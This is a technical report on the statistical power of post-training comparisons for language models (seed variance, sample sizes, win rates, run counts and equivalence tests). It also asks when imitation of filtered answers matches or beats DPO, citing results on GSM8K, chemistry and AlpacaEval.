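The training seed sets the order of the data and the starting values of any newly added weights. In *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language*, Kirouane and Petrocheilos (2026) fine-tuned a 36-billion-parameter Qwen model three times to reason in Greek, changing only the seed, and tested each model on the same 1,000 questions. The scores were 76.2, 68.7 and 76.4, with a standard deviation of 4.4 points. The usual error bar for 1,000 questions, ±3.4 points, corresponds to a standard error of 1.7, so the seed caused more than twice as much variation as the choice of questions. The new runs invalidated all five conclusions about data and recipes that they had already written down.

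Write $n$ for the number of test prompts, $k$ for the number of training runs per arm, $v$ for the variance across prompts of the difference between two models' scores, and $s$ for the standard deviation between runs of the same method. The variance of the measured difference between two methods is then roughly

$$\frac{v}{n}+\frac{2s^2}{k}.$$

The second term does not contain $n$, so adding questions does not reduce it. Suppose $s$ is 2 points, each method has one run, and the two models disagree on 20% of 1,000 right-or-wrong questions. The standard error of the difference is then 3.2 points. Using 100,000 questions would reduce it only to 2.8, whereas ten runs per method on the original 1,000 questions would reduce it to about 1.7.

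Whether a comparison needs several training runs depends on the claim. Card, Henderson and colleagues (2020), in *With Little Power Comes Great Responsibility*, distinguish comparing two trained models from comparing two training algorithms. A developer choosing which of two finished models to ship only needs enough prompts to tell them apart. Anyone who claims that DPO beats supervised fine-tuning on filtered outputs also needs several runs of each method, because the claim covers models that nobody has trained yet.

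### The sample-size formula

The usual target is 80% power in a two-sided test at the 5% level. Such a test reports a difference in only 5% of experiments where none exists, and it detects a true difference of the chosen size in 80% of experiments. The number of prompts this takes is

$$n=\frac{(z_{\alpha/2}+z_\beta)^2\,v}{\delta^2}=\frac{7.85\,v}{\delta^2},$$

where $\delta$ is the difference to detect, and 7.85 is the square of 1.96 (for the 5% level) plus 0.84 (for 80% power). Halving $\delta$ quadruples the number of prompts. Solving for $\delta$ instead gives the minimum detectable effect of a test set whose size is already fixed.

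If the two models answer different prompts, $v$ is $\mathrm{Var}(s_A)+\mathrm{Var}(s_B)$, the sum of the variances of their scores. If they answer the same prompts, the developer can subtract one score from the other on each prompt, and the paired form applies:

$$v=\mathrm{Var}(s_A)+\mathrm{Var}(s_B)-2\,\mathrm{Cov}(s_A,s_B).$$

Two models usually find the same prompts hard, so the covariance is positive and pairing saves prompts at no cost. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, gives the paired formula in a version that also allows for several sampled answers per prompt:

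$$v=\omega^2+\frac{\sigma_A^2}{K_A}+\frac{\sigma_B^2}{K_B}.$$

Here $\omega^2$ is the variance across prompts of the difference between the models' average scores, $\sigma_A^2$ and $\sigma_B^2$ are the variances in score among each model's answers to the same prompt, and $K_A$ and $K_B$ are the numbers of answers sampled from each model.

In Miller's worked example, two models have scores that are uniform between 0 and 1, correlate at 0.5 and involve no sampling noise. Miller sets $v$ at 1/9 and calculates that detecting a 3-point difference takes 969 questions. But each variance is 1/12 and the covariance is 1/24, so $v$ should be 1/12 and 727 questions are enough. Without pairing, $v$ would be 1/6 and the requirement would double to 1,454.

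Sampling more answers per prompt helps when prompts are scarce. Suppose each model answers 198 right-or-wrong questions, with the same spread of difficulty and the same correlation as above. The minimum detectable effect is 12.9 points with one answer per question and 6.8 points with ten. Further answers add little, because the variance between questions remains. Lowering the temperature is not a substitute, because it can increase that variance. In another of Miller's examples, a temperature of zero triples it by turning evenly spread probabilities of a correct answer into all-or-nothing scores.

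All these formulas assume independent prompts. Miller found that allowing for groups of related questions tripled the standard error on DROP, a reading test that asks many questions about each passage. The developer in the running example would have the same problem if ten of the test prompts came from one customer's complaint.

### Head-to-head win rates

A head-to-head win rate is already a paired measure, because the judge compares both models' answers to each prompt. If a win counts as 1 and a loss as 0, the variance for two equally good models is 0.25, and the formula becomes $n=1.96/\delta^2$, where $\delta$ is the win rate's distance from 50%.

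| True win rate | Prompts needed |
|---|---|
| 52% | about 4,900 |
| 53% | about 2,180 |
| 55% | about 785 |
| 58% | about 307 |
| 60% | about 196 |
| 65% | about 87 |

The model described near the start of this report, which won on 116 of 200 prompts, had a win rate of 58%, with a 95% confidence interval from about 51% to 65%. A test on 100 prompts, the number Zhang and Ranganath used, can reliably detect only a win rate of 64% or more. A human evaluation on 300 prompts can reliably detect a win rate of about 58% or more.

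Ties reduce the variance of the win rate. Suppose the judge sees each pair in both orders, and conflicting verdicts count as ties worth half a win. If 30% of prompts end in ties, detecting a 55% win rate takes about 550 prompts instead of 785. The reduction is less useful than it seems because ties also pull the win rate towards 50%.

Many published comparisons are indirect. AlpacaEval compares each model with a fixed third model on 805 prompts, and readers then compare the two win rates. If both are near 50% and the reader treats them as independent, the minimum detectable effect is

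$$2.80\sqrt{\frac{0.25+0.25}{805}}\approx 7.0\text{ points}.$$

Someone who has both sets of verdicts can pair them by prompt. If the two sets had a correlation of 0.5, pairing would lower the limit to 4.9 points, but most papers publish only the averages.

Comparing two models directly takes far fewer verdicts than comparing each with a third. Suppose model A beats model B 55% of the time, and B ties with model C. Under the Bradley–Terry model, A also beats C about 55% of the time. Detecting the difference between A and B takes 785 verdicts head to head. Detecting it through C, without a paired analysis, takes 1,570 prompts with two verdicts each, or 3,140 verdicts. If C is instead strong enough to beat both models about 90% of the time, the same difference in quality produces a gap of only two percentage points in their win rates against C, and detecting it takes around 4,000 prompts.

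### Right-or-wrong scores

When a checker marks answers right or wrong, questions that both models get right or both get wrong contribute nothing to the difference. Let $b$ be the share of questions that only model A answers correctly and $c$ the share that only model B answers correctly. The difference in accuracy is $\delta=b-c$, the disagreement rate is $d=b+c$, and the variance of the paired difference is $d-\delta^2$, so

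$$n=\frac{7.85\,(d-\delta^2)}{\delta^2}.$$

The matching significance test is McNemar's, which divides the squared difference between the two counts of disagreements by their sum. The difference is significant at the 5% level if the result exceeds 3.84.

GSM8K, the set of school mathematics problems that Li used, has 1,319 test problems. The minimum detectable effect is about 2.4 points if two models disagree on 10% of them, 3.4 points at 20% and 4.9 points at 40%. A developer can estimate the disagreement rate, $d$, from the prompts set aside for tuning. Card and colleagues found that disagreement on validation data predicted disagreement on test data almost perfectly for SQuAD 2.0, a question-answering benchmark.

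A test set that looks large enough can be far too small. Suppose it has 500 questions, the new model is truly 2 points better, and the two models disagree on 10% of questions, with only the new model right on 6% and only the old one right on 4%. The test then has only about 25% power, and reaching 80% would take about 1,950 questions. If the result is significant, the measured gain will average nearly 4 points, because with so few questions only an overestimate can reach significance. A significant lead for DPO or for imitation in a small study is therefore probably overstated, even if the direction is right.

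Even a test with thousands of questions can be too small to reliably distinguish models with similar scores. *Resolution Diagnostics for Paired LLM Evaluation* (Kotawala, 2026) examined the top ten models on a leaderboard for MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice test with 12,032 questions. For four of the nine pairs of adjacently ranked models, the test was too small to detect a gap of the observed size with 80% power. Grouping the questions by subject raised the number of such pairs to six.

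Kotawala also describes a common mistake with standard power calculators. Several of them return the number of prompts per model for an unpaired comparison. Multiplying that number by one minus the correlation to correct for pairing gives half the right answer. For accuracies of 65% and 60% and a correlation of 0.3, this gives 515 prompts instead of 1,028. Kotawala describes Miller's formula as unpaired, but it already subtracts the covariance, so correcting it again for pairing would also give too small a number.

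### The number of training runs

For training runs the calculation has the same form. If both methods have a standard deviation $s$ between runs and the test set is large, the number of runs per arm is about

$$k=15.7\left(\frac{s}{\delta}\right)^2.$$

If the standard deviation is 5 points, detecting a 5-point gain takes 16 runs per arm, a 3-point gain takes 44, and a 2-point gain takes 99.

With few runs this formula is too optimistic, because the developer has to estimate $s$ from the same runs. Welch's t-test allows for this. Colas, Sigaud and Oudeyer recommend it for comparing algorithms in *How Many Random Seeds?* (2018) because it does not assume that both methods vary equally from run to run. It divides the difference between the two average scores by $\sqrt{s_1^2/k+s_2^2/k}$ and compares the result with a t-distribution, which has heavier tails than the normal distribution when $k$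 is small. The table gives approximate minimum detectable effects for this test at 80% power. The last two columns use the standard deviation of plain DPO in Li's largest experiment and the standard deviation that Kirouane and Petrocheilos measured.

| Runs per arm | Minimum detectable effect, in standard deviations | With $s=2.27$ points | With $s=4.4$ points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 3.1 | 7.0 | 14 |
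| 5 | 2.0 | 4.6 | 9 |
| 10 | 1.3 | 3.0 | 6 |
| 16 | 1.0 | 2.3 | 4.5 |

It is hard to know which column applies before running the experiment. *How Does Post-Training Shape LLM Value Preferences?* (2026) measured variation over three seeds for five sequences of training stages on three models. The typical spread in its main score, which tracks agreement with the Democratic Party, varied sixfold, from 0.012 to 0.076. The paper also reports that DPO generally made results less sensitive to the seed. A small pilot is not enough to tell which column applies. Kirouane and Petrocheilos calculate that their three runs are compatible with a true standard deviation anywhere from 2.3 to 27.7 points.

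A correctly applied test can still give a significant result when two methods are equally good. Colas and colleagues ran two reinforcement learning algorithms on a simulated running robot with five seeds each. The learning curves looked clearly different and Welch's test gave p = 0.031, yet the two algorithms performed equally well. A test at the 5% level produces such a false positive in about one of every 20 comparisons of equal methods, so a researcher who tries several variants will eventually get one.

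### Li's 240 runs

Li's study is the largest direct comparison of SFT, DPO and IPO in this report, with about 240 runs on Qwen 2.5 models. The table gives the accuracy of the main offline methods on GSM8K.

| Method | 0.5 billion parameters | 1.5 billion | 3 billion | 7 billion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 19.6% | 31.2% | 10.7% | 75.8% |
| SFT | 34.0% | 54.4% | 18.4% | 76.4% |
| DPO | 34.0% | 49.1% | 14.4% | 83.9% |
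| IPO | 34.5% | 52.2% | not run | 81.4% |
| SimPO | 26.1% | 38.7% | 6.9% | 85.8% |

SFT ranked first at 1.5 and 3 billion parameters but last at 7 billion, where SimPO went from worst to best. The evidence for these rankings is much stronger at some sizes than at others.

At 1.5 billion parameters, each method has three separate training runs. SFT scored 53.9%, 55.2% and 54.0%, and DPO scored 49.6%, 49.4% and 48.2%. The 5.3-point gap is nearly nine times its standard error between runs. It also exceeds 3.4 points, the smallest gap detectable on GSM8K when two models disagree on 20% of the problems. SFT's 2.1-point lead over IPO is less secure. It is significant across seeds, but if two single models disagree on 20% of GSM8K's 1,319 problems, the measured gap between them must be about 2.4 points to be significant.

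At 7 billion parameters, each method has in effect one run. DPO's 7.4-point lead over SFT is too large for the choice of problems to explain. The lead would be 2.3 times its standard error, just enough to be statistically significant, if the standard deviation between runs were 2.27 points, but only 1.2 times if it were 4.4 points. Part of the gap also comes from formatting, and SimPO drops from first place to just above SFT under the more flexible checker.

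The study used gold solutions for SFT and pairs of the model's own answers for the preference methods, so it shows only that one combination of loss and data beat another at each size. More runs would not separate the effect of the loss from that of the data.

Li also tested the 1.5-billion-parameter models on MATH, a set of 5,000 harder problems. The five methods tested scored within 0.54 points of one another, and Li notes that SimPO rose from last to second. But if two models disagree on 20% of the problems, a test of this size can detect only differences of about 1.8 points or more, so the order on MATH is close to random. The results do show that gains on GSM8K barely carried over to harder mathematics.

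### The seed bug

Li's first experiments contained an error that is easy to make. The training code shuffled the data with PyTorch's standard DistributedSampler, which uses seed 0 unless the code passes it another one. Li's code did not pass one, so changing the seed had no effect, and three supposed repetitions of DPO at 1.5 billion parameters all scored exactly 51.18%.

Li found that the seed had not been working, which made repeated runs identical, and reran the 1.5-billion-parameter models with the seed fixed. DPO's three new runs averaged 49.1%, and all of them scored below the original figure. SimPO fell from 43.4% to 38.7%. SFT's score barely changed, so its lead over DPO grew from 3.5 points to 5.3. The ranking did not change, but the original DPO score had been about two points too high despite its reported error of ±0.0. The results at 0.5 and 7 billion parameters still come from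 the original code, so their error bars are zero because the same run was counted several times.

The corrected error bars are also too small. For SFT and the preference methods, Li's formula divides the sum of the squared deviations by the number of runs, while the usual estimate divides by one less than that number. With three runs, this understates the standard deviation by 18%. At 3 billion parameters, DPO's two runs scored 16.5% and 12.4%. Li gives a standard deviation of 2.0 points, but the usual estimate is 2.8.

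A developer can catch this kind of bug by training for a few steps with two different seeds and comparing the losses. If the losses match to the last digit, the code is not using the seed.

### Nineteen variants and one power claim

Li's other main experiment compared plain DPO with 19 alternatives, including IPO, ORPO and DPO-Positive, at 1.5 billion parameters with five seeds each. Plain DPO averaged 49.8%, with a standard deviation of 2.27 points. If all the methods were equally good and the tests were independent, testing 19 alternatives at the 5% level would produce at least one false positive 62% of the time. Li therefore applied the Bonferroni correction, dividing the 5% level by the 19 tests, and required p < 0.0026.

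None of the alternatives was significantly better by this standard. ORPO came closest, with a lead of 4.1 points (p = 0.013), followed by DPO-Positive with 3.9 points (p = 0.019) and IPO with 2.6 points (p = 0.061). SimPO was 11.5 points worse, which was the only significant difference. Li concludes that the choice of loss function makes a difference of about one point and that developers can safely use plain DPO.

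This conclusion depends on a mistaken claim that five seeds give 80% power to detect differences of 1.0 point or more. With five runs per arm, the smallest difference detectable at that power is about two standard deviations, or 4.6 points here. Correcting for 19 tests raises it to about 3.4 standard deviations, or nearly 8 points. For a true difference of one point, the experiment had roughly a 10% chance of a significant result before correction and about 1% after it. Detecting that difference reliably would have taken about 80 runs per arm.

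The standard deviations are uncertain. Li reports that 12 of the 20 methods ended with exactly the same training loss under all five seeds, which suggests that the bug still affected them. Identical models that always pick the most probable token should get identical scores, but every method's scores varied. The three reruns of plain DPO with a working seed had a standard deviation of only about 0.75 points. If that is the true value, five runs could detect a difference of 1.5 points before correction and about 2.6 after it, which is better but still not enough to detect a difference of 1.0.

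So the experiment is good evidence against SimPO at this size and with these settings, but weak evidence about everything else. A developer could get stronger evidence with a modest amount of computing time. One DPO run at 1.5 billion parameters took Li 20 minutes on a single H100 processor, so 80 runs would take about 27 hours. At 7 billion parameters, a run took six hours, so the same experiment would need 480 hours per arm.

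### "Not significantly different" is not "equal"

Colas and colleagues warn that a non-significant result shows only a lack of evidence for a difference. The confidence interval shows how large the difference could still be. For IPO against plain DPO in Li's sweep, the 95% interval runs from about −0.2 to 5.4 points, so the data are compatible both with no advantage for IPO and with an advantage as large as the gap between SFT and DPO at the same size.

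To show that two methods are about equally good, a researcher needs an equivalence test. Before seeing the results, the researcher chooses a margin, the largest difference that would not matter in practice. One test then checks that the difference is above minus the margin, and another checks that it is below the margin. Running both at the 5% level is the same as checking whether the 90% confidence interval lies entirely between those two limits.

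In a different field, Lin (2026), in *Where Do Reported Long-Video QA Gains Come From?*, tested whether choosing video frames intelligently helps a model answer questions about long videos more than taking frames at even intervals. On 900 questions, Lin's method gained 1.2 points, with a 90% interval from −1.2 to 3.7. This result passes an equivalence test with a margin of 5 points and fails one with a margin of 3. It therefore rules out the larger gains that some papers in that field report, but not a gain of two or three points.

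Lin also drew random subsets of 200 questions, and the sign of the gain reversed in 35.8% of them. The minimum detectable effect at that size was between 8.3 and 10.4 points, while most of the gains under study were between 1 and 5 points.

Showing that two models are equivalent takes slightly more prompts than detecting a difference as large as the equivalence margin. If the models are tied, showing that the win rate is within 5 points of 50% takes about 860 prompts at 80% power, and a margin of 3 points takes about 2,380. If one model is slightly better, the number of prompts rises quickly, because the confidence interval is closer to one edge of the margin and must be narrower to fit inside it.

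### A plan for the running example

The developer mainly wants to know whether DPO on the pairs beats imitating the best of eight answers. Before testing, the developer sets the margin, the number of runs, the number of prompts and the rule for interpreting the result.

The margin depends on how much extra compute and tuning DPO requires. In the running example, a single DPO run takes about 26% more total compute than imitation, and DPO also needs a larger search for good settings. If the developer decides that DPO is worth this only when its answers win at least 55% of head-to-head comparisons, the margin is 5 percentage points on either side of 50%.

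A simple design accounts for chance variation from both training runs and test prompts. The developer chooses the best settings for each method, trains each method five times with different seeds, and forms five pairs with one run from each method. Both models in a pair answer the same 1,000 test prompts, and each pair gets a different set, so the test uses 5,000 prompts in total. The judge compares the two answers to each prompt in both orders. This produces five independent win rates, and the spread among them reflects both the seeds and the prompts. A one-sample t-test then checks whether their average differs from 50%.

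Suppose the true win rate varies from pair to pair with a standard deviation of 2 points. Measuring it on 1,000 prompts adds a standard error of 1.6 points, which brings the combined standard deviation to about 2.5. With five pairs, the test can then detect a difference of 4.3 points, which is within the margin. If the seeds cause a standard deviation of 3 points instead, the developer needs six pairs. The test uses the observed spread, so a wrong guess about the standard deviation can reduce the test's power but does not cause extra false alarms.

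Training accounts for most of the extra compute. In the units of the earlier compute table, four additional runs of each arm take 72 for imitation and 144 for DPO, which together is about the same as the DPO search for settings. Generating and judging the 10,000 test answers takes about 18. With only one run per arm, 5,000 prompts would show which of the two models is better but would provide little evidence about which method is better.

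All five runs train on the same 80,000 sampled answers, so the spread between them doesn't include variation from sampling those answers. Measuring that variation would require sampling and judging a new set for each pair of runs, which would use 96 units each time. The design also can't correct for a biased judge, whose errors would shift all five win rates in the same direction.

The four-arm design adds four comparisons, because it also compares each method with the starting model and the combined arm. The developer names imitation versus DPO as the primary comparison and tests it at the full 5% level. For the other four, Holm's method is a less strict alternative to Bonferroni. It tests the smallest p-value against 0.05/4, the next against 0.05/3 and so on, and stops at the first that fails. Applying Bonferroni to all five comparisons instead would increase the number of prompts needed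 by about 50%, and the number of runs by a larger percentage.

The decision follows from the confidence intervals for DPO's average win rate over imitation.

| Result | Conclusion | Choice |
|---|---|---|
| 90% interval lies within 45–55% | any difference is too small to matter | imitation, because it is cheaper |
| 95% interval lies above 50%, and the 90% interval extends past 55% | DPO is better, perhaps by enough to matter | DPO |
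| 95% interval lies below 50%, and the 90% interval extends below 45% | imitation is better | imitation |
| anything else | the experiment is inconclusive | more runs, or imitation by default |

A developer who keeps adding runs until the result is significant will eventually cross the threshold by chance. One solution is to plan two analyses in advance, the second after five more pairs of runs, and to use wider intervals in both, with 97.5% replacing 95% and 95% replacing 90%. This raises the minimum detectable effect at the first analysis from 4.3 points to about 5.3.

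## When imitation of filtered answers ties or wins

Filtered imitation can match or beat DPO even in a fair comparison with enough prompts and runs. Published results suggest this is likely when the chosen answers carry nearly all the information, the model still gets most answers wrong, the rejected answers are badly chosen, or the targets are already about as good as they can get. A developer can check for each of these conditions before training.

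### When the chosen answers carry most of the signal

*What Matters in Data for DPO?* works out what DPO's ideal solution looks like when each chosen answer comes from a distribution $\pi_w$ and each rejected answer comes independently from another, $\pi_l$. Given a pair of answers $a$ and $b$, the odds that $a$ is the chosen one are $\pi_w(a)\pi_l(b)$ to $\pi_w(b)\pi_l(a)$. DPO fits $\beta$ times the margin to the logarithm of these odds, so its optimum is

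$$\pi_{\mathrm{DPO}}(y\mid x)\;\propto\;\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)\left(\frac{\pi_w(y\mid x)}{\pi_l(y\mid x)}\right)^{1/\beta}.$$

This holds whether or not preferences follow the Bradley–Terry model. If the rejected answers are ordinary samples from the reference model and $\beta=1$, the optimum is $\pi_w$, which is what perfect SFT on the chosen answers would produce. The formula also suggests why the exact quality of the rejected answers may not matter much. An answer that almost never appears among the chosen ones gets almost no probability, whether it is common or very common among the rejected ones.

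The researchers add that a policy is unlikely to become much better than its chosen answers. Their formula doesn't support this at the usual values of $\beta$. If the chosen answer is the best of eight samples from the reference model and the rejected one is a fresh random sample, the ratio of their densities is $8u^7$, where $u$ is the answer's quality quantile under the reference model. With $\beta=0.1$, the optimal policy has a density proportional to $u^{70}$. This is the best-of-71 distribution, which beats the reference model 98.6% of the time, compared with 88.9% for perfect imitation of the chosen answers. Real training stops well short of this optimum, so the case for a tie has to depend on how training behaves in practice.

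A second result in the paper is about training. It keeps the chosen answers fixed and has the current model write a new rejected answer at every step. A model's probabilities always sum to one, so the gradient of the log-probability averages to zero over the model's own samples:

$$\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_\theta}\big[\nabla\log\pi_\theta(y\mid x)\big]=\nabla\sum_y\pi_\theta(y\mid x)=0.$$

While margins are small, DPO's weight on every pair stays near one half. The push on the rejected answers then cancels out on average, leaving approximately

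$$\nabla\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{DPO}}\approx\frac{\beta}{2}\,\nabla\Big[\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{SFT}}+\frac{\beta}{2}\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi_\theta\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})\Big].$$

This form of online DPO is roughly SFT with a weak KL penalty. The approximation gets worse as the margin grows, and it holds only when the rejected answers are typical of the current policy. Offline DPO on randomly sampled rejected answers meets that condition only at the first step. The running example never meets it, because its rejected answer is always the worst of eight.

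The researchers trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 model, which had already been through SFT, on about 41,600 UltraFeedback prompts. Each prompt had five answers, mostly from other models, and a reward model ranked them from best to worst. The table gives length-controlled win rates on AlpacaEval 2, where the starting model scored 12.7%.

| Chosen answer | Rejected answer | Win rate |
|---|---|---|
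| best | worst | 36.5% |
| best | low | 34.5% |
| best | medium | 34.2% |
| best | high | 33.6% |
| high | worst | 30.9% |
| medium | worst | 26.7% |
| low | worst | 25.8% |
| best | none (SFT) | 35.8% |

Lowering the chosen answer from best to low reduced the win rate by 10.7 points, while raising the rejected answer from worst to high reduced it by only 2.9. Changing the chosen answer also changes the gap between the two, so a further test used identical chosen answers and different gaps. Widening the gap by 1.6 points of reward raised the win rate by 1.4 points, and in a second set of pairs, widening it by 3.2 raised the win rate by 0.8.

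SFT on the best answers did better than three of the four DPO models that used the same chosen answers, and came within a point of the fourth. Online DPO reached 37.6%. On a smaller dataset of 4,603 prompts, SFT scored 18.7%, online DPO 19.0% and the four offline DPO models between 19.2% and 20.9%. AlpacaEval has only 805 prompts, so none of these gaps is reliable. The scores are averages of three runs, but the paper doesn't report how much the runs varied, and it reports one learning rate for each method rather than a search.

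### When the model still gets most answers wrong

Imitation can also do well because a model's accuracy is low. *Distillation, Self-Training, and the Fragility of Learned Chemical Reasoning*, from October 2026, trained models to predict the product of a chemical reaction. A program marks an answer right only if it matches the recorded molecule exactly. The researchers first fine-tuned two Qwen models on a teacher's explanations of 40,000 reactions, then trained them almost entirely on their own samples. For filtered imitation, they sampled eight answers per reaction from the smaller model and trained it on all the correct ones except the longest. For DPO, they sampled 16 answers per reaction, chose a correct one at random and rejected the wrong one whose product was most similar to the right product.

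| Training | 8 billion parameters | 27 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1.2% | 26.3% |
| Teacher's explanations | 31.0% | 79.0% |
| Teacher → filtered imitation | 38.9% | 79.3% |
| Teacher → DPO | 37.1% | 78.8% |
| Teacher → filtered imitation → DPO | 42.8% | 79.6% |

For the smaller model, filtered imitation added 7.9 points (95% interval 6.5 to 9.3), and DPO after it added another 3.9 (2.6 to 5.2). Skipping imitation and using only DPO lowered the final result by 5.7 points (4.6 to 6.9). Imitation alone beat DPO alone by 1.8 points, but the two weren't matched. Imitation updated all the model's weights and took 46 GPU-hours, while DPO trained a small set of added weights for about 20 GPU-hours. The DPO loss also included a weak imitation term.

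Every trained model in the table comes from a single run, so the intervals reflect only the choice of test reactions. If scores varied between runs with a standard deviation of 2 points, the difference between two single runs would have a standard error of about 2.8 points. The gain from imitation would then be 2.8 standard errors, the loss from skipping imitation about two, and DPO's later gain 1.4. The 1.8-point lead in the direct comparison would be less than one standard error, which makes that comparison a tie.

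DPO's extra 3.9 points also depend on the scoring rule. The smaller model sometimes states its answer without closing its reasoning section. If the scorer ignores those answers, imitation still adds 8.3 points but DPO adds only 0.4, which is not significant. Imitation had reduced the share of unclosed responses from 16.4% to 10.5%, and DPO raised it to 18.5%. This may be because imitation copies finished answers in full, while DPO gives little weight to an ending that the chosen and rejected answers share. DPO also made the model more likely to abandon its answers when challenged. Telling the model it was wrong, whether or not it was, lowered its score by 4.1 points after imitation and 9.2 after DPO.

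In the chemistry study, the share of training samples already correct after the teacher stage predicted how much self-training helped. That share was 16.6% for the smaller model and 85.8% for the larger one. The larger model solved 65.5% of the training reactions in all eight attempts, so it could learn nothing from most of its samples. Rebalancing its imitation data towards reactions it solved only some of the time still raised accuracy by only 0.3 points.

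Low accuracy can't be the full explanation, though, because the untrained 8-billion-parameter model had the lowest accuracy of all and almost no correct answers to learn from. A more useful measure is the gap between what a model solves at least once in eight attempts and what it solves in a single attempt. After the teacher stage, this gap was 35 points for the smaller model (51.8% against 16.6%) and 11 for the larger (97.2% against 85.8%). Self-training mostly narrows this gap rather than teaching new chemistry. Over both stages, the smaller model's single-attempt accuracy rose by 12.9 points, but the share of test reactions it solved at least once in nine attempts rose by only 4.1.

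The rejected answer in a pair is also less informative when the model is weak. Suppose the right answer has a probability of 15% and twenty wrong answers share the remaining 85% equally. Eliminating one wrong answer and spreading its probability proportionally over the rest raises the right answer's probability to only 15.7%. Most of the improvement has to come from raising the right answer's probability directly, which imitation also does.

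I would not infer a threshold from these results, because they come from two models with different pretraining. The larger model's DPO run was also much shorter, at 378 steps compared with 3,000, so a longer run might have shown an effect.

### When the rejected answers are badly chosen

Early evidence that poor preference pairs can cancel DPO's advantage comes from mathematics. In *RL on Incorrect Synthetic Data Scales the Efficiency of LLM Math Reasoning*, Setlur, Garg and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned 7-billion-parameter models on problems and solutions written by GPT-4 Turbo and Gemini 1.5 Pro. They then sampled solutions from the fine-tuned model. Training on up to four correct samples per problem worked as well as doubling the teacher-written data. DPO on pairs of correct and incorrect solutions did not improve on the fine-tuned model, even after they tuned $\beta$.

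A wrong solution usually contains a lot of correct work. If the mistake comes in step six of eight, DPO also lowers the probability of the five sound steps before it. Setlur and colleagues instead sampled completions from each point in a wrong solution to find the step from which the model could rarely recover, and ended the rejected response at that step. DPO on these pairs worked as well as training on eight times as much teacher-written data.

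In these experiments, errors fell slowly with the amount of data $D$, roughly as $D^{-0.15}$ on GSM8K and $D^{-0.05}$ on MATH. Eight times the data therefore means only about 27% fewer errors on GSM8K and 10% fewer on MATH, and twice the data means about 10% and 3% fewer. The step-by-step pairs also take much more sampling. With eight wrong solutions of six steps each and five completions per step, one problem needs 240 extra completions.

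As noted earlier, imitation can train the model on faulty solutions that reach the right answer, because they pass the filter. When Setlur and colleagues kept adding the model's own solutions to a fixed set of problems, performance levelled off, and on GSM8K it eventually fell.

*Iterative Reasoning Preference Optimization* (Pang, Yuan et al., 2024) compared the two methods on ARC-Challenge, a set of multiple-choice science questions, using the same samples from the 70-billion-parameter Llama 2 Chat. It also tested DPO with an added SFT term on the chosen answers.

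| Training (one round) | GSM8K | MATH | ARC-Challenge |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 55.6% | 12.5% | 77.8% |
| SFT on the chosen answers | 65.2% | 16.8% | 79.8% |
| DPO | 61.8% | 12.4% | 82.8% |
| SFT on the chosen answers, then DPO | 60.3% | 10.5% | 83.5% |
| DPO with an SFT term | 73.1% | 17.7% | 84.8% |

Imitation beat plain DPO on both mathematics tests, and running DPO after imitation undid all of imitation's gain on MATH. On ARC, plain DPO beat imitation. This may be because ARC questions have only about four options, so ruling out a wrong one helps a lot, and because a lucky guess can get bad reasoning past the filter.

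On GSM8K, plain DPO made the chosen solutions less likely during training, which is the likelihood displacement described earlier. Adding a small imitation term prevented this. For a 200-token solution, the term's gradient on the chosen solution starts at a tenth of DPO's and matches it only when the margin reaches about 30 nats. These results therefore favour imitation over plain DPO, but not over DPO with an imitation term. However, SFT raised the probability of the rejected solutions almost as much as that of the chosen ones.

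Later results differ on whether the term is always needed. *Building Math Agents with Multi-Turn Iterative Preference Learning* (2024) added it to an iterative form of DPO and found that performance fell. Its best model had three epochs of SFT first, but that may not explain why the term was unnecessary, since Pang and colleagues found that SFT before plain DPO didn't help on mathematics. The chemistry study still used a term of this kind in 2026.

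Rejected answers can also be a poor choice because the model would never have written them. DPO can then lower its loss by learning to distinguish two sources of text, which does little to correct the model's own mistakes. The experiments in *What Matters in Data for DPO?* suggest that where rejected answers come from can matter more than their quality. When the chosen answers were the best available, including the model's own answers in 10% of the pairs raised the win rate from 34.5% to 39.4%. With weaker chosen answers, the gain was 1.9 points. Under the paper's procedure, the model's answer could also become the chosen one if it scored higher, so better chosen answers may account for some of the improvement.

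### When the targets are already strong

If the target answers are far better than anything the model writes, imitating them gives the model information that pairs of its own answers lack. That is why SFT on GPT-4's answers did about as well as preference training for Sharma and colleagues, and it may be why SFT on reference solutions beat DPO in Li's experiments at 1.5 billion parameters. *Is Preference Alignment Always the Best Option to Enhance LLM-Based Translation?* (2024) studies the same choice empirically in translation, another task with good human references.

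A target can also contain all the information the model needs, so that the rejected answer adds nothing. In *An Empirical Study of SFT-DPO Interaction and Parameterization in Small Language Models*, Feng and Yang (2026) trained GPT-2 (124 million parameters) to decide whether two questions mean the same thing. The correct label was the chosen answer and the other label was the rejected one. SFT reached 89.87% accuracy, DPO without SFT 89.46%, and SFT followed by DPO 90.05%.

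In theory, the two methods should tie when there are only two labels. Let $z$ be the log-odds of the correct label. The SFT loss is $-\log\sigma(z)$. Feng and Yang's version of DPO has no reference model, so its loss is $-\log\sigma(\beta z)$. Both losses depend only on $z$ and fall as it rises, because making one label more likely makes the other less likely.

Each of those figures comes from one run, and Feng and Yang picked the best checkpoint using the same 40,430 examples on which they report results. They treat the differences as descriptive. The gain from adding DPO was larger when the SFT baseline was weaker. When they trained only a small set of added weights, DPO raised accuracy from 87.70% to 88.48%.

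The other task was to continue Shakespeare's sonnets, with the original lines as targets and the model's attempts as rejected answers. DPO gained at most 0.28 points on chrF, a measure of overlapping characters that runs from 0 to 100. When only the sampling seed changed, the SFT model's score had a standard deviation of 0.28. With 131 poems for training and 12 for development, the experiment was too small to detect a modest benefit. In both tasks the targets were human labels or texts, so the results apply to a model's own filtered answers only where those are similarly hard to improve on.

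*Insights into Alignment* (Saeidi, Verma and colleagues, 2024) is weaker evidence for SFT than it looks. It concluded that SFT is "still enough" for MMLU, a broad multiple-choice test. The SFT model scored 60.9%, and further training with DPO or IPO lowered the score to 59.9%. But DPO applied to the raw Mistral model, with no SFT, scored 63.1%. The SFT and preference stages also used different datasets, so the study can't separate the effect of the loss from that of the data.

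### Checks before training, and signs in the logs

Most of the checks below reuse samples the developer already has. The last column describes what a tie from each cause would probably look like.

| Possible cause of a tie | Check before training | Sign in the logs |
|---|---|---|
| Chosen answers carry most of the signal | Compare the average score of the rejected answers with that of ordinary samples from the model. Similar averages make a tie more likely. | The log-probability of held-out chosen answers rises by about the same amount in both arms. |
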